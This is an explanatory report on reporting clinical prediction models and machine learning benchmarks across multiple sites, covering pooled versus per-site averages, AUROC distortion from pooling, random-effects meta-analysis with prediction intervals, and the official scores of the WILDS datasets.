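# Per-site results and pooled averages: how clinical statistics and machine learning benchmarks report performance across sites

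## Why can one average mislead about a model used at many sites?

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or an X-ray, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Developers usually build it on records from a handful of hospitals, and many others may then use it. In August 2025, the software vendor Epic Systems reported that 731 US hospitals were running the second version of its model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). By June 2026, US regulators had issued 1,614 authorizations for AI-enabled medical devices (*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

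A hospital considering such a model wants to know how well it will perform on the hospital's own patients. The evidence is often a single figure computed across all the sites where the model was tested. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of cardiovascular risk models, examined 50 studies with patients from several centres. In 39 of them, the analysis ignored which centre each patient came from.

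Those places are sites, which clinical writers also call centres or clusters. Machine learning researchers call them domains or environments, and include countries, cameras and laboratory batches as well as hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test datasets, formalises the idea by giving each domain d its own fixed probability distribution P_d over inputs and correct answers, and treating the data as a whole as a mixture of these distributions.

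Hospitals differ in this sense for ordinary reasons. Patients at one hospital go through the same referral routes and care, so they resemble one another more than they resemble patients elsewhere, as Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. Laboratories use different equipment, and some hospitals see far more of a disease than others. Such differences affected the Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the leg, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) describe in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. Its developers designed it for hospital outpatients, among whom 3% of the "low risk" group had a clot, but in general practice 12% of that group did.

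### What a model can be good or bad at

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is the simplest measure of performance. For models that output a risk, statisticians ask for two further properties. The first is discrimination, the ability to separate patients with the outcome from patients without it. It is usually measured by the C statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

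Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the disease. A quick check is the ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O), which should be 1. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the model would predict half as many cases.

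Averaging is especially risky for calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Riley and colleagues describe another leg-clot model that was tested in 12 studies. Its average E/O was 1.02, which looks almost perfect, but the range calculated for a new population (a prediction interval) ran from 0.38 to 2.72. At the low end, the model predicts well under half of the cases that occur, and at the high end, nearly three times as many as occur. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) likewise identifies calibration as the aspect of performance that differs most notably between centres.

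The Epic model has a related problem. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems and found respectable AUROCs at all of them, from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

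It also matters where the test patients come from. An in-distribution test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses patients from other hospitals. Camelyon17, one of Koh and colleagues' datasets, consists of small image patches from lymph node slides at five hospitals, which a model must check for tumour tissue. A standard model classified 93.2% of patches correctly in-distribution and 70.3% at a hospital absent from its training data. The 70.3% comes from a single unseen hospital, though. Accuracy at another might have been 85% or 60%, and reasoning about that variation requires a statistical model of how sites differ.

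### Two levels of variation

Write θₖ for the true performance at site k: the score the model would get there on an unlimited supply of that site's patients. Nobody observes θₖ. A test on nₖ patients yields an estimate that misses it by some chance error eₖ:

estimate at site k = θₖ + eₖ, where eₖ has mean 0 and variance σₖ²

The true values themselves differ from site to site:

θₖ = μ + uₖ, where uₖ has mean 0 and variance τ²

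Here μ is the mean over sites and τ² (tau-squared) is the between-site variance, so an observed site score varies around μ with variance τ² + σₖ². Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) use this model for the C statistic in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, with normally distributed chance errors.

Only σₖ² depends on the number of patients. For accuracy it equals θₖ(1 − θₖ)/nₖ, so at a true accuracy of 90% the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 patients and 0.3 points with 10,000. If true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, increasing the number of patients per hospital from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the observed scores from 5.8 points to 5.0. Adding more patients cannot reduce it below 5 points.

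The same arithmetic limits how precisely anyone can estimate the average. If a study covers four hospitals with 10,000 patients each, treating the 40,000 patients as one big sample gives a standard error of 0.15 points. That is far too small for an estimate of μ, the mean over hospitals of this kind. The right figure is about 2.5 points (τ divided by the square root of 4), because the study has sampled only four hospitals. Adding hospitals would reduce this error, but adding patients at the same four would barely change it, and neither would reduce τ itself.

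None of this applies to a fifth hospital unless the sites are exchangeable, meaning that the new hospital is drawn from the same pool, and in the same way, as the tested ones. Results from four university hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a rural clinic, whichever formula is used.

### Three summaries of two hospitals

Suppose a model is right for 90% of 9,000 patients at hospital A and for 60% of 1,000 patients at hospital B. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.3 and 1.5 points.

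| Summary | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | (8,100 + 600) / 10,000 | 87% | For what share of all these patients was the model right? |
| Site average | (90% + 60%) / 2 | 75% | How well does it do at the average hospital? |
| Worst-domain score | lower of 90% and 60% | 60% | How badly did it do at the worst hospital tested? |

All three are correct, but neither average matches the model's accuracy at either hospital. The pooled average also depends on how many patients each hospital has, which has nothing to do with the model. If hospital A had the 1,000 patients and hospital B the 9,000, with the accuracy at each unchanged, the pooled average would drop from 87% to 63%, while the site average would stay at 75%.

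In general, the pooled average minus the site average equals the covariance between site size and site score, divided by the mean site size. Here that is 600 / 5,000, or 12 points. The two averages therefore differ only when size and performance are correlated, which Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, call informative cluster size. In their fictional trial, a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The average over people is 1.4 and the average over clusters is 3. Differences in staffing or in the kinds of people served could produce such a pattern. A prediction model may also do better at the largest test site because that site supplied its training data, in which case the pooled average will overstate its performance at the other sites.

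Which average to prefer depends on the purpose. Kahan and colleagues recommend the average over people when the aim is something like reducing deaths in a population, and see a use for the average over clusters when the aim is to change how doctors prescribe. By the same logic, a health ministry counting wrong diagnoses across a country wants a pooled figure. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model is one more site, so the number of patients site A contributed should not matter to it.

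The choice of weights can change the average considerably in real data. Van Klaveren and colleagues predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres, one of which supplied 494 of the patients. The average of the centres' C statistics was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when each centre was weighted by the statistical precision of its estimate.

### How pooling changes an AUROC

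Pooled accuracy is a weighted mean of the hospitals' own accuracies, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Pooled AUROC, however, can fall outside the range of the hospitals' own AUROCs. AUROC is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without, and many pairs in the pooled data contain patients from different hospitals, which no single hospital's AUROC includes.

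Suppose hospitals C and D each have 100 patients, and 50 patients at C and 10 at D have the disease. The model has an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital, but it gives every patient at C a higher score than any patient at D, perhaps because the make of the scanner affects its scores.

| Patient with disease | Patient without disease | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2,500 | 1,750 |
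| D | D | 900 | 630 |
| C | D | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| D | C | 500 | 0 |
| All | All | 8,400 | 6,880 |

The pooled AUROC is 6,880 / 8,400, or 0.82, although the AUROC at each hospital is only 0.70. If the model ranked patients at random within each hospital, the pooled figure would still be 0.74. Pooling can also lower the AUROC. If every score at D were higher than every score at C, the pooled figure would be 0.34, even with an AUROC of 0.70 at each hospital.

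Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on test images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the Clinical Center's alone. Ranking the combined test images only by hospital, without using their content, gave an AUROC of 0.861. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the model scored 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The two separate figures were a much better guide to that result than the pooled one.

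How much an AUROC could owe to site alone is easy to work out. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give every patient the disease rate of his or her own site as a score and derive the resulting AUROC. With Pₖ patients who have the disease and Nₖ who do not at site k, disease rate pₖ, and totals P and N, it is

[ Σ PⱼNₖ over pairs of sites with pⱼ > pₖ, plus ½ Σ PⱼNₖ over pairs with pⱼ = pₖ ] / (P × N)

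where a site also pairs with itself. For C and D this gives the 0.74 of the coin-tossing model. For the five sets of voice recordings that Polak and colleagues studied, in which between 11% and 52% of speakers had depression, it gives 0.697. Classifiers working from the recordings scored 0.63 to 0.73 in pooled tests and below 0.5 on datasets left out of training. Language and recording conditions differ between the datasets too, so unequal depression rates need not explain the whole drop. They do seem to explain much of it: when the researchers subsampled the datasets to a common rate, the gap between the two kinds of test fell from 0.21 to 0.02 for one way of encoding the speech, and from 0.11 to slightly below zero for another.

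The formula needs only counts, so a reader can apply it to published tables. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, report AUROCs of about 0.86 for predicting deaths from covid-19 in the combined data of five Brazilian hospitals, where death rates ran from 6.9% to 60.8%. Applying the formula to their counts gives an AUROC of 0.76 from hospital identity alone. Models trained and tested separately at each hospital reached at most 0.73 at the two hospitals with the highest death rates. These models differ from the combined one, so the comparison is looser than in the pneumonia case, but a doctor at either hospital should not expect 0.86.

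Pooling predictions from several sites can give a lower AUROC than averaging the per-site results. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a study of dialysis patients at four centres, left out each centre in turn and reported AUROCs of 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773 at the omitted centres, a mean of 0.66. The AUROC for all the predictions together was 0.601.

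van Klaveren and colleagues argue that pairs from the same hospital are the relevant ones when a model supports decisions within hospitals, since a doctor choosing whom to treat first chooses among the patients on the ward. Pairs from different hospitals would matter to someone allocating patients or beds across a region. That is a rarer use.

### When a model fails at a new site

In this report, a deployment failure means that a model's true performance at a new site falls below a minimum that its users set in advance. The definition uses true performance, θ, because an unlucky sample of 50 patients can push an estimate below the minimum even when the model's true performance is acceptable. Users need to set the minimum before seeing the results because afterward they could choose one that the model passes. For calibration, where errors can run in either direction, the minimum is replaced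 by an acceptable range, such as an E/O between 0.8 and 1.25.

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) defines a closely related measure, the "probability of acceptable performance", which is the chance that the performance of a model developed on n patients falls within a target range chosen beforehand. In that measure, performance varies with which patients happen to be in the training sample, whereas in a deployment failure it varies with the site.

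Under the two-level model, the average alone does not determine the risk of failure. Two models could both have a mean accuracy of 85% over sites, with normally distributed θₖ, but different values of τ. If the limit is 75%, fewer than one site in 2,000 falls below it when τ is 3 points, compared with about one in six when τ is 10 points.

In practice, we need to know which summary of the tested sites best predicts failure at an untested one. The candidates are the pooled average, the site average, the worst-domain score, a low quantile such as the 10th percentile of site scores, and an estimate of the between-site variance, τ², with its resulting prediction interval. Machine learning benchmarks mostly report averages or worst-domain scores, while clinical statisticians favour estimating τ².

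## How does clinical statistics report differences between hospitals?

Clinical statisticians use meta-analysis, the practice of combining results from separate studies. They treat each hospital as a small validation study, then estimate the average performance and how far true performance varies around it. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* (Snell, Hua and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method for prediction models. The main result is a range for the model's performance at a hospital that has not yet used it.

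### Estimating the average and the spread

The calculation fits the two-level model, in which site k has a true performance θₖ and the result of a test there differs from θₖ by chance. It has three steps.

1. For each site, compute the score Yₖ and its chance variance sₖ². Snell and colleagues get the variance by bootstrapping: they redraw the site's patients at random many times and see how much the score moves. From then on they treat sₖ² as known.
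2. Estimate the between-site variance τ². If the sites are about the same size, τ² is roughly the variance of the observed scores minus the chance variance. Observed scores with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and chance errors of 3 points, imply a τ of √(5.8² − 3²), or about 5 points. For sites of unequal size, software finds τ² by restricted maximum likelihood, which looks for the value that best explains the observed scatter.
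3. Average the scores, giving site k the weight wₖ = 1/(τ² + sₖ²). The estimated mean is μ̂ = Σ wₖYₖ / Σ wₖ, and its standard error is SE = 1/√(Σ wₖ). Snell and colleagues enlarge the standard error slightly because τ² is itself an estimate.

If τ is zero, these weights depend only on precision, so large sites dominate μ̂. If τ is large compared with the chance errors, every site counts almost equally. For two hospitals with 100 and 10,000 patients, a true accuracy near 90% and a τ of 5 points, the larger hospital counts 100 times as much as the smaller one in a pooled average, but only 1.4 times as much with these weights. The ratio is so much smaller because having more patients reduces a hospital's chance error but not the variation between hospitals.

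### Why statisticians transform the scores first

The model assumes that true performance follows a normal distribution, which is symmetric and has no limits. A C statistic cannot exceed 1 and an E/O ratio cannot fall below 0, so neither fits this assumption well on its original scale.

Ratios can be averaged on the log scale so that errors by the same factor in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if one model predicts half the cases that occur and another predicts twice as many, their ratios of expected to observed cases (E/O) are 0.5 and 2. The plain average of these ratios is 1.25, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives an E/O of 1.

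For the C statistic, analysts usually use the logit, ln(C / (1 − C)), which stretches the scale near its ends. The step from 0.90 to 0.95 is almost as long in logits as the step from 0.80 to 0.90. According to a study protocol that Debray and colleagues reproduce, the reason for the transformation is that the C statistic is unlikely to be normally distributed on its original scale. After the calculation, the analyst converts the mean and the ends of each interval back to ordinary C statistics and ratios. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, a large study by de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), uses both transformations. Snell and colleagues left the C statistic untransformed and call for more research on the choice of scale. Their C statistics were near 0.7 and varied little, so the choice probably made little difference to their results.

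### The trouble with I²

Many medical papers describe the spread between sites with a percentage called I². It is the share of the variation in the observed scores that comes from true differences and not from chance, roughly

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is a typical chance variance. Authors usually report it alongside Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances of the site scores from their average, each divided by its chance variance. If the sites differed only by chance, Q would be about K − 1 for K sites. A much larger value is evidence that τ is above zero.

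Neither number measures how much performance varies between hospitals. As sites get bigger, s² shrinks, so I² approaches 100% for any τ above zero. A model with accuracy near 90%, 100 patients per site and a τ of 5 points has an I² of 74%. A model with similar accuracy, 10,000 patients per site and a τ of only 1 point has an I² of 92%, even though its accuracy varies far less between sites. In a milder real example, Snell and colleagues estimated a τ of 0.019 for the C statistics of both a thrombosis model and a breast cancer model, but I² was 37% for the first and 49% for the second.

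Riley and colleagues warn that I² can mislead when studies are large, and they recommend a prediction interval instead.

### Deriving the prediction interval

A new hospital has true performance θ_new = μ + u_new. The best guess before any testing there is μ̂, and the error of that guess has two parts:

θ_new − μ̂ = u_new + (μ − μ̂)

The difference between a new hospital's true value and the estimated mean μ̂ has two parts: the hospital's own departure from the true mean, with variance τ², and the error in μ̂, with variance SE². The new hospital's data were not used to estimate μ̂, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up to τ² + SE².

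If τ were known exactly, 95% of new hospitals would fall within 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²) of the estimate. But τ comes from only K sites, and an estimate that happens to be too small would make the range too narrow. Statisticians therefore replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution, which has heavier tails. The usual choice is K − 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer for each of the two quantities estimated, μ and τ². The approximate 95% prediction interval is

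μ̂ ± t(K−2) × √(τ² + SE²)

The confidence interval for the mean is μ̂ ± 1.96 × SE. It describes uncertainty about the mean and leaves out u_new. As the number of sites grows, it shrinks towards zero width, while the prediction interval approaches about 2τ on either side of the mean.

The table shows both for a study that estimates τ at 5 percentage points, with sites large enough to make chance errors negligible.

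| Sites | t(K−2) | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | ± 5.7 points | ± 73 points |
| 5 | 3.18 | ± 4.4 points | ± 17 points |
| 10 | 2.31 | ± 3.1 points | ± 12 points |
| 20 | 2.10 | ± 2.2 points | ± 11 points |
| 100 | 1.98 | ± 1.0 points | ± 10 points |

Most of the benefit of extra sites comes by about the tenth. After that, the prediction interval is wide only if hospitals really differ.

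The interval is for the model's true performance at a new hospital. If that hospital tests the model on 100 of its own patients, the observed score will vary more widely, because the test adds its own chance variance. Only data from new sites can show whether intervals built this way really contain 95% of them.

### Two models, two verdicts

A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. The leg-clot model has an average E/O of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32 and a prediction interval of 0.38 to 2.72. Riley and colleagues report an I² of 97% for the 12 studies, which had between 153 and 1,768 patients each.

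We can calculate τ from the published intervals. On the log scale, the confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.13. The prediction interval extends 0.984 on either side of its centre, and dividing that by t(10) = 2.228 gives √(τ² + SE²) = 0.442. So τ is √(0.442² − 0.13²), or about 0.42. A population one standard deviation above the mean therefore has an E/O about e^0.42, or 1.5, times the average. Over 90% of the variance in the prediction comes from τ², so recruiting more patients in the same 12 studies would barely narrow the prediction interval.

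This model's C statistic was more stable, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 0.73, but modest. Riley and colleagues judged that the model was inadequate and needed recalibration or additional predictors.

Their other case is QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers had tested it on 176 general practices in England and Wales, and independent researchers had tested it on 364 more, but both groups reported only pooled results. Riley and colleagues reanalysed each of the 364 practices separately. The average C statistic was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833 and a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88.

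QRISK2's prediction interval is about 17 times as wide as its confidence interval, a larger ratio than for the thrombosis model. But QRISK2 still performs well, because even the bottom of its prediction interval is moderately good discrimination. The position of the prediction interval matters to a new practice, while a large ratio between the two widths mostly shows that the study had many sites.

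Riley and colleagues plot each practice's C statistic against its precision, since a chart with one line for each of the 364 practices would be unreadable. They draw limits within which 95% of practices should fall, so about 18 would fall outside by chance alone. They use the plot to pick out practices worth investigating, especially those below the lower limit.

### From an interval to a chance of failure

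A prediction interval gives a range for the model's performance at 95% of new sites, but a hospital usually wants to know how likely the model is to be acceptable there. Statisticians can estimate that probability from the same numbers. For the thrombosis model, suppose that an acceptable E/O lies between 0.8 and 1.25.

- On the log scale, the limits are −0.223 and 0.223, and the mean is 0.020.
- Subtracting the mean and dividing by 0.442 puts the limits at −0.55 and 0.46.
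- A t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has 37.5% of its probability between those values.

The chance of failure is therefore 62.5%, with about a 30% chance of a ratio below 0.8 and a 33% chance of one above 1.25. Snell and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same 12 studies in a slightly different way and found an interval of 0.41 to 2.54, which gives a similar chance of acceptable performance, 40% instead of 37.5%.

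The confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.32, happens to nearly match the acceptable range. A reader who mistook it for a forecast would think the model is almost certain to work at a new site, but it is more likely to fail there than to work.

For QRISK2, the same calculation on the logit scale gives about a 1% chance that a new practice has a C statistic below 0.75, and about an 18% chance that it is below 0.80. These figures are rough because they come from rounded intervals. Strictly, they also require a Bayesian interpretation, in which the t distribution represents what one should believe about the new site, starting from almost no prior information. Snell and colleagues explicitly adopt this interpretation.

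### Requiring discrimination and calibration together

A usable model needs both good discrimination and good calibration at the same site. Snell and colleagues extend the method to several measures at once, estimating how much each varies and how they vary together. They define "good" performance as a C statistic of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close together.

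Their breast cancer example covers 7,435 women in eight countries. For each country, they built a model on the other seven and tested it on the one left out. Such a model needs a baseline death rate for the new country, and they compared three ways of supplying it.

| Source of the baseline rate | Mean C statistic | Mean slope | Prediction interval for slope | Chance of good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
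| Data from the new country | 0.711 | 1.003 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 67% |
| Average of the other countries | 0.711 | 0.994 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 22% |
| Nearest other country | 0.710 | 0.961 | 0.15 to 1.78 | 15% |

The three options have nearly identical averages but clearly different chances of good performance. The comparison favors the first option, because the researchers estimated the baseline rate from the same patients on whom they then tested the model.

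The thrombosis example shows why the two measures need a joint analysis. Without local data, the separate prediction intervals imply about a 28% chance that the C statistic reaches 0.7 in a new population, and a 41% chance that the slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance of meeting both requirements, but the joint analysis gives 4%. The joint figure is lower because the two measures rise and fall together, so populations that meet the first requirement tend to fail the second. Where the predictors work unusually well, the model separates patients better, but its predictions are not extreme enough for that population and the slope rises above 1.

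The result also depends heavily on the limits chosen. If the limits are relaxed to a C statistic of at least 0.65 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, the chance that the same thrombosis model meets them rises from 4% to 71%. Snell and colleagues recommend setting the limits beforehand in a published protocol.

### What guidelines require and what studies do

In 2016, Riley and colleagues proposed that validation studies with many clusters should report performance in each cluster, along with a random-effects analysis and 95% prediction intervals for both discrimination and calibration. TRIPOD-Cluster, the formal guideline that Debray and colleagues published in 2023, is less specific. Its checklist has 19 main items. Authors should report performance "overall and for each cluster", describe how they quantified any differences between clusters, and take those differences into account when interpreting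 the results. The items do not name a statistic for quantifying the differences, so I² would be acceptable.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published in 2024, covers all prediction models, including machine learning models. Its guidance on differences between clusters, such as hospitals, is weaker. Authors should describe "if and how" they handled these differences, and report results on differences in performance "if examined". A study of 20 hospitals that never compared them could comply by reporting that it had not. For studies that account for clusters, the statement refers authors to TRIPOD-Cluster.

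Clinical studies vary in how they report differences between hospitals. De Jong and colleagues tested eight covid-19 models on about 47,000 patients in 27 clusters and reported a prediction interval beside each confidence interval, including in the abstract. A model by Xie and colleagues did very well on average, with 4% fewer deaths than predicted. However, its prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths ran from 0.21 to 4.28, so deaths in a new cluster could range from about a fifth of the number predicted to more than four times that number. A model by Wang and colleagues did worse on average, with 35% fewer deaths than predicted, but its interval was much narrower, from 0.23 to 1.89.

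Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a more common style in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*. They reviewed 241 validation cohorts for 75 models and pooled C statistics for the 24 models with at least three validations at the same time point. Their random-effects analysis produced an estimate of τ for each pooled model, but they judged heterogeneity by Q and I², counting an I² above 50% as significant. Their main text gives confidence intervals but no prediction intervals.

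This affects the review's conclusions. The review describes one score, CLIF-C ACLF, as robust across different causes of liver disease, partly because its confidence intervals were narrower. But CLIF-C ACLF was also among the scores with the most validation cohorts, and a confidence interval narrows as cohorts accumulate even if performance varies just as much from one to the next. The score may well be robust, but its narrower intervals are not evidence of that. The review could not have calculated a useful interval for calibration by any method, because about 90% of the validations did not report calibration.

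### Objections to the prediction interval

With very few sites, the prediction interval can become too wide to use. In *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an index of the risk of death at three US health systems. They measured how well it ranked patients with the same score on SOFA-2, a standard scale of organ failure. The index's AUROC was on average 0.119 higher than that of ranking by age, with a confidence interval of 0.049 to 0.188. The prediction interval ran from −0.768 to 1.005, even though two AUROCs cannot differ by more than 1.

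The interval for a fourth site extends down to −0.7, although the gains at the three observed sites were 0.189, 0.094 and 0.073. Nearly all of its width comes from the multiplier of 12.71 for one degree of freedom. The same mean and τ estimated from ten sites would give an interval of about −0.03 to 0.26.

The wide interval arguably reflects, accurately, how little one can learn about τ from three sites. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude from it that the benefit at a new hospital could be smaller or absent. A Bayesian analysis, which Snell and colleagues mention as an alternative, could narrow the interval by adding outside evidence on how much such models usually vary, but the result would depend partly on the evidence chosen. Including more sites is a better solution, and Riley and colleagues suggest reserving at least 20 clusters for validation when a database contains hundreds.

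The assumption of a normal distribution is a second weak point. An average over many sites is fairly insensitive to the shape of the distribution, but a prediction interval describes its tails. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is vulnerable if the assumption is wrong. In their breast cancer data, seven countries had similar patterns of deaths over time and one differed, which does not look much like a normal distribution. When they used the average baseline rate and left that country out, the τ of the calibration slope fell from 0.22 to 0.16, and the chance of good performance rose from 22% to 32%.

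Working on the log or logit scale helps with skewed scores but not with a single outlier. To deal with an outlier, Snell and colleagues add site characteristics to the analysis to see whether they explain the differences. This is useful if researchers can tell in advance which group a new country belongs to. With only eight countries, though, it is easy to find an explanation for any exception after the fact. A study as large as QRISK2 has less need to assume how scores are distributed across practices, because the distribution can be examined directly.

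The most serious objection is that the tested sites are rarely a random sample. Riley and colleagues note that studies whose investigators are willing to share patient data may not be representative of the evidence as a whole. For large databases, they advise deliberately choosing validation clusters that cover a wide range of populations. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it may exaggerate how much performance would vary across typical new sites. Testing only a group of similar teaching hospitals would understate that variation.

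The meaning of "a new site" can be unclear. In the covid-19 study, some clusters were single hospitals and others were whole countries, so the prediction intervals mix variation between hospitals with variation between countries. In the sepsis study, one of the three sites was the health system where Zhu and colleagues had built the index. The gain there was 0.189, measured on patients held out from training. A new hospital is more like the other two sites, where the gains averaged 0.084, because they didn't supply training data either.

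No change to the formula can correct for this. Riley and colleagues recommend that authors report how they found the sites, how many they approached, what proportion agreed, and whether the sites that took part resemble those that did not. A hospital can then judge whether it belongs to the population that the interval describes.

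## What do machine learning shift benchmarks report?

A machine learning benchmark is a public task with fixed training data, test data and scoring. Researchers use it mainly to compare training methods. They train a model with each method and rank the methods by the models' test scores. In benchmarks for distribution shift, the test data come from different sites, or a different mix of sites, than the training data. Because the ranking requires one number per model, these benchmarks have to combine the results from many sites into a single official score.

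WILDS contains ten such datasets. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models did much worse under the shift. They left out several others, such as one of driving scenes, where they found no substantial drop. The drops in WILDS are therefore larger than a typical change of site would cause.

### Ten datasets and their official scores

| Dataset and task | Domains | Official score | Reason for the choice |
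|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: name the animal in a photo | 323 camera traps | Macro F1, a mean over species | Rare species matter most to conservation |
| Camelyon17: find tumour tissue | 5 hospitals | Average accuracy | Half of the image patches show tumour, so plain accuracy is reasonable |
| RxRx1: identify the genetic treatment of cells | 51 laboratory batches | Average accuracy | The rarest cell type has too little training data for a worst-case score |
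| OGB-MolPCBA: predict the results of 128 lab tests on molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | Average precision, a mean over the tests | Only 1.4% of results are positive |
| GlobalWheat: find wheat heads in field photos | 47 photo sessions | Mean of the session accuracies | Sessions differ greatly in size, and some are harder than others |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | 8 demographic identities mentioned | Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups | Models may link an identity with toxicity |
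| FMoW: classify land use from satellite images | 16 years, 5 world regions | Accuracy in the worst region | Models should not work only where data are plentiful |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 African countries, urban and rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Earlier models mostly told towns from countryside |
| Amazon: predict a review's star rating | Thousands of reviewers | 10th percentile of reviewers' accuracies | Models should work for nearly every user |
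| Py150: complete Python code | 8,421 code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Programmers mostly use completion for these |

Only GlobalWheat's official score is an average across sites. The scores for CivilComments, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon depend on the weakest groups or users. The other five scores pool the test cases regardless of site.

The iWildCam score, macro F1, is an average over species in which each species counts equally. Cameras do not count equally, since one contributed a single image and another 8,494. Scores can also shift by several points with the choice of sites, even when dozens are chosen at random. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned cameras to the validation and test sets, yet the same standard models reached 62.7% accuracy on the 32 validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras, while macro F1 was lower on the test cameras, at 31.0 compared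 with 37.4. Koh and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how many photos were empty and which species happened to appear.

### Average for new sites, worst case for familiar groups

Koh and colleagues set different goals for two kinds of shift. In domain generalization, every test domain is new to the model, and the goal is low average error. In subpopulation shift, every test group also appears in the training data, though in different proportions, and the goal is low error in the group where the model performs worst.

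The mixture model behind WILDS helps to explain the second goal. If group d has error rate R_d and makes up a share q_d of the test cases, the overall error is

Σ q_d R_d ≤ max R_d

whatever the shares are. Someone who knows the groups but not their future proportions can therefore use the worst group's error as a ceiling on the overall error. The ceiling depends on R_d staying the same and on no new groups appearing. A hospital that supplied no test data is a new group, so the inequality gives it no guarantee.

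Several datasets combine the two kinds of shift, and their official scores mostly follow the same rule. FMoW tests models on later years than they were trained on, but in the same five regions, so its score is the accuracy in the worst region, pooled over the new years. PovertyMap likewise pools the new countries and uses the worse of the results for urban and rural areas. Amazon is the exception, because its score is a low quantile across reviewers even though all its test reviewers are new. Koh and colleagues took this choice from research on federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together.

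A hospital considering a model developed elsewhere is a new domain, so the rule calls for an average, even though an average gives no information about the between-site variance τ². The reasons for avoiding a worst-case score in RxRx1 and GlobalWheat also partly concern what makes a competition workable. A biologist studying the rare cell type would still want to know how the model performs on it.

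### How much the choice changes the result

For four datasets, the same standard models have both an average score and a lower official score. The table shows how these two scores differ, but the models date from 2021, so it is not a guide to what current models can do.

| Dataset | Average or overall score | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 92.2% | 56.0% (worst group) |
| Amazon | 71.9% | 53.8% (10th percentile) |
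| FMoW | 53.0% | 32.3% (worst region) |
| PovertyMap | 0.78 | 0.45 (worse of urban and rural) |

For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues split the comments mentioning each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Without that split, the model could appear equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging non-toxic comments that mention one and missing toxic comments that mention the other. Accuracy was 57.4% on one of the weak groups, toxic comments mentioning religions other than Christianity and Islam. This group has 520 of the 133,782 test comments, so misclassifying all of them would have lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

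The choice of score also changes which model ranks higher. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, average accuracy fell from the ordinary model's 92.2% to 89.8%, but accuracy in the worst group rose from 56.0% to 69.2%.

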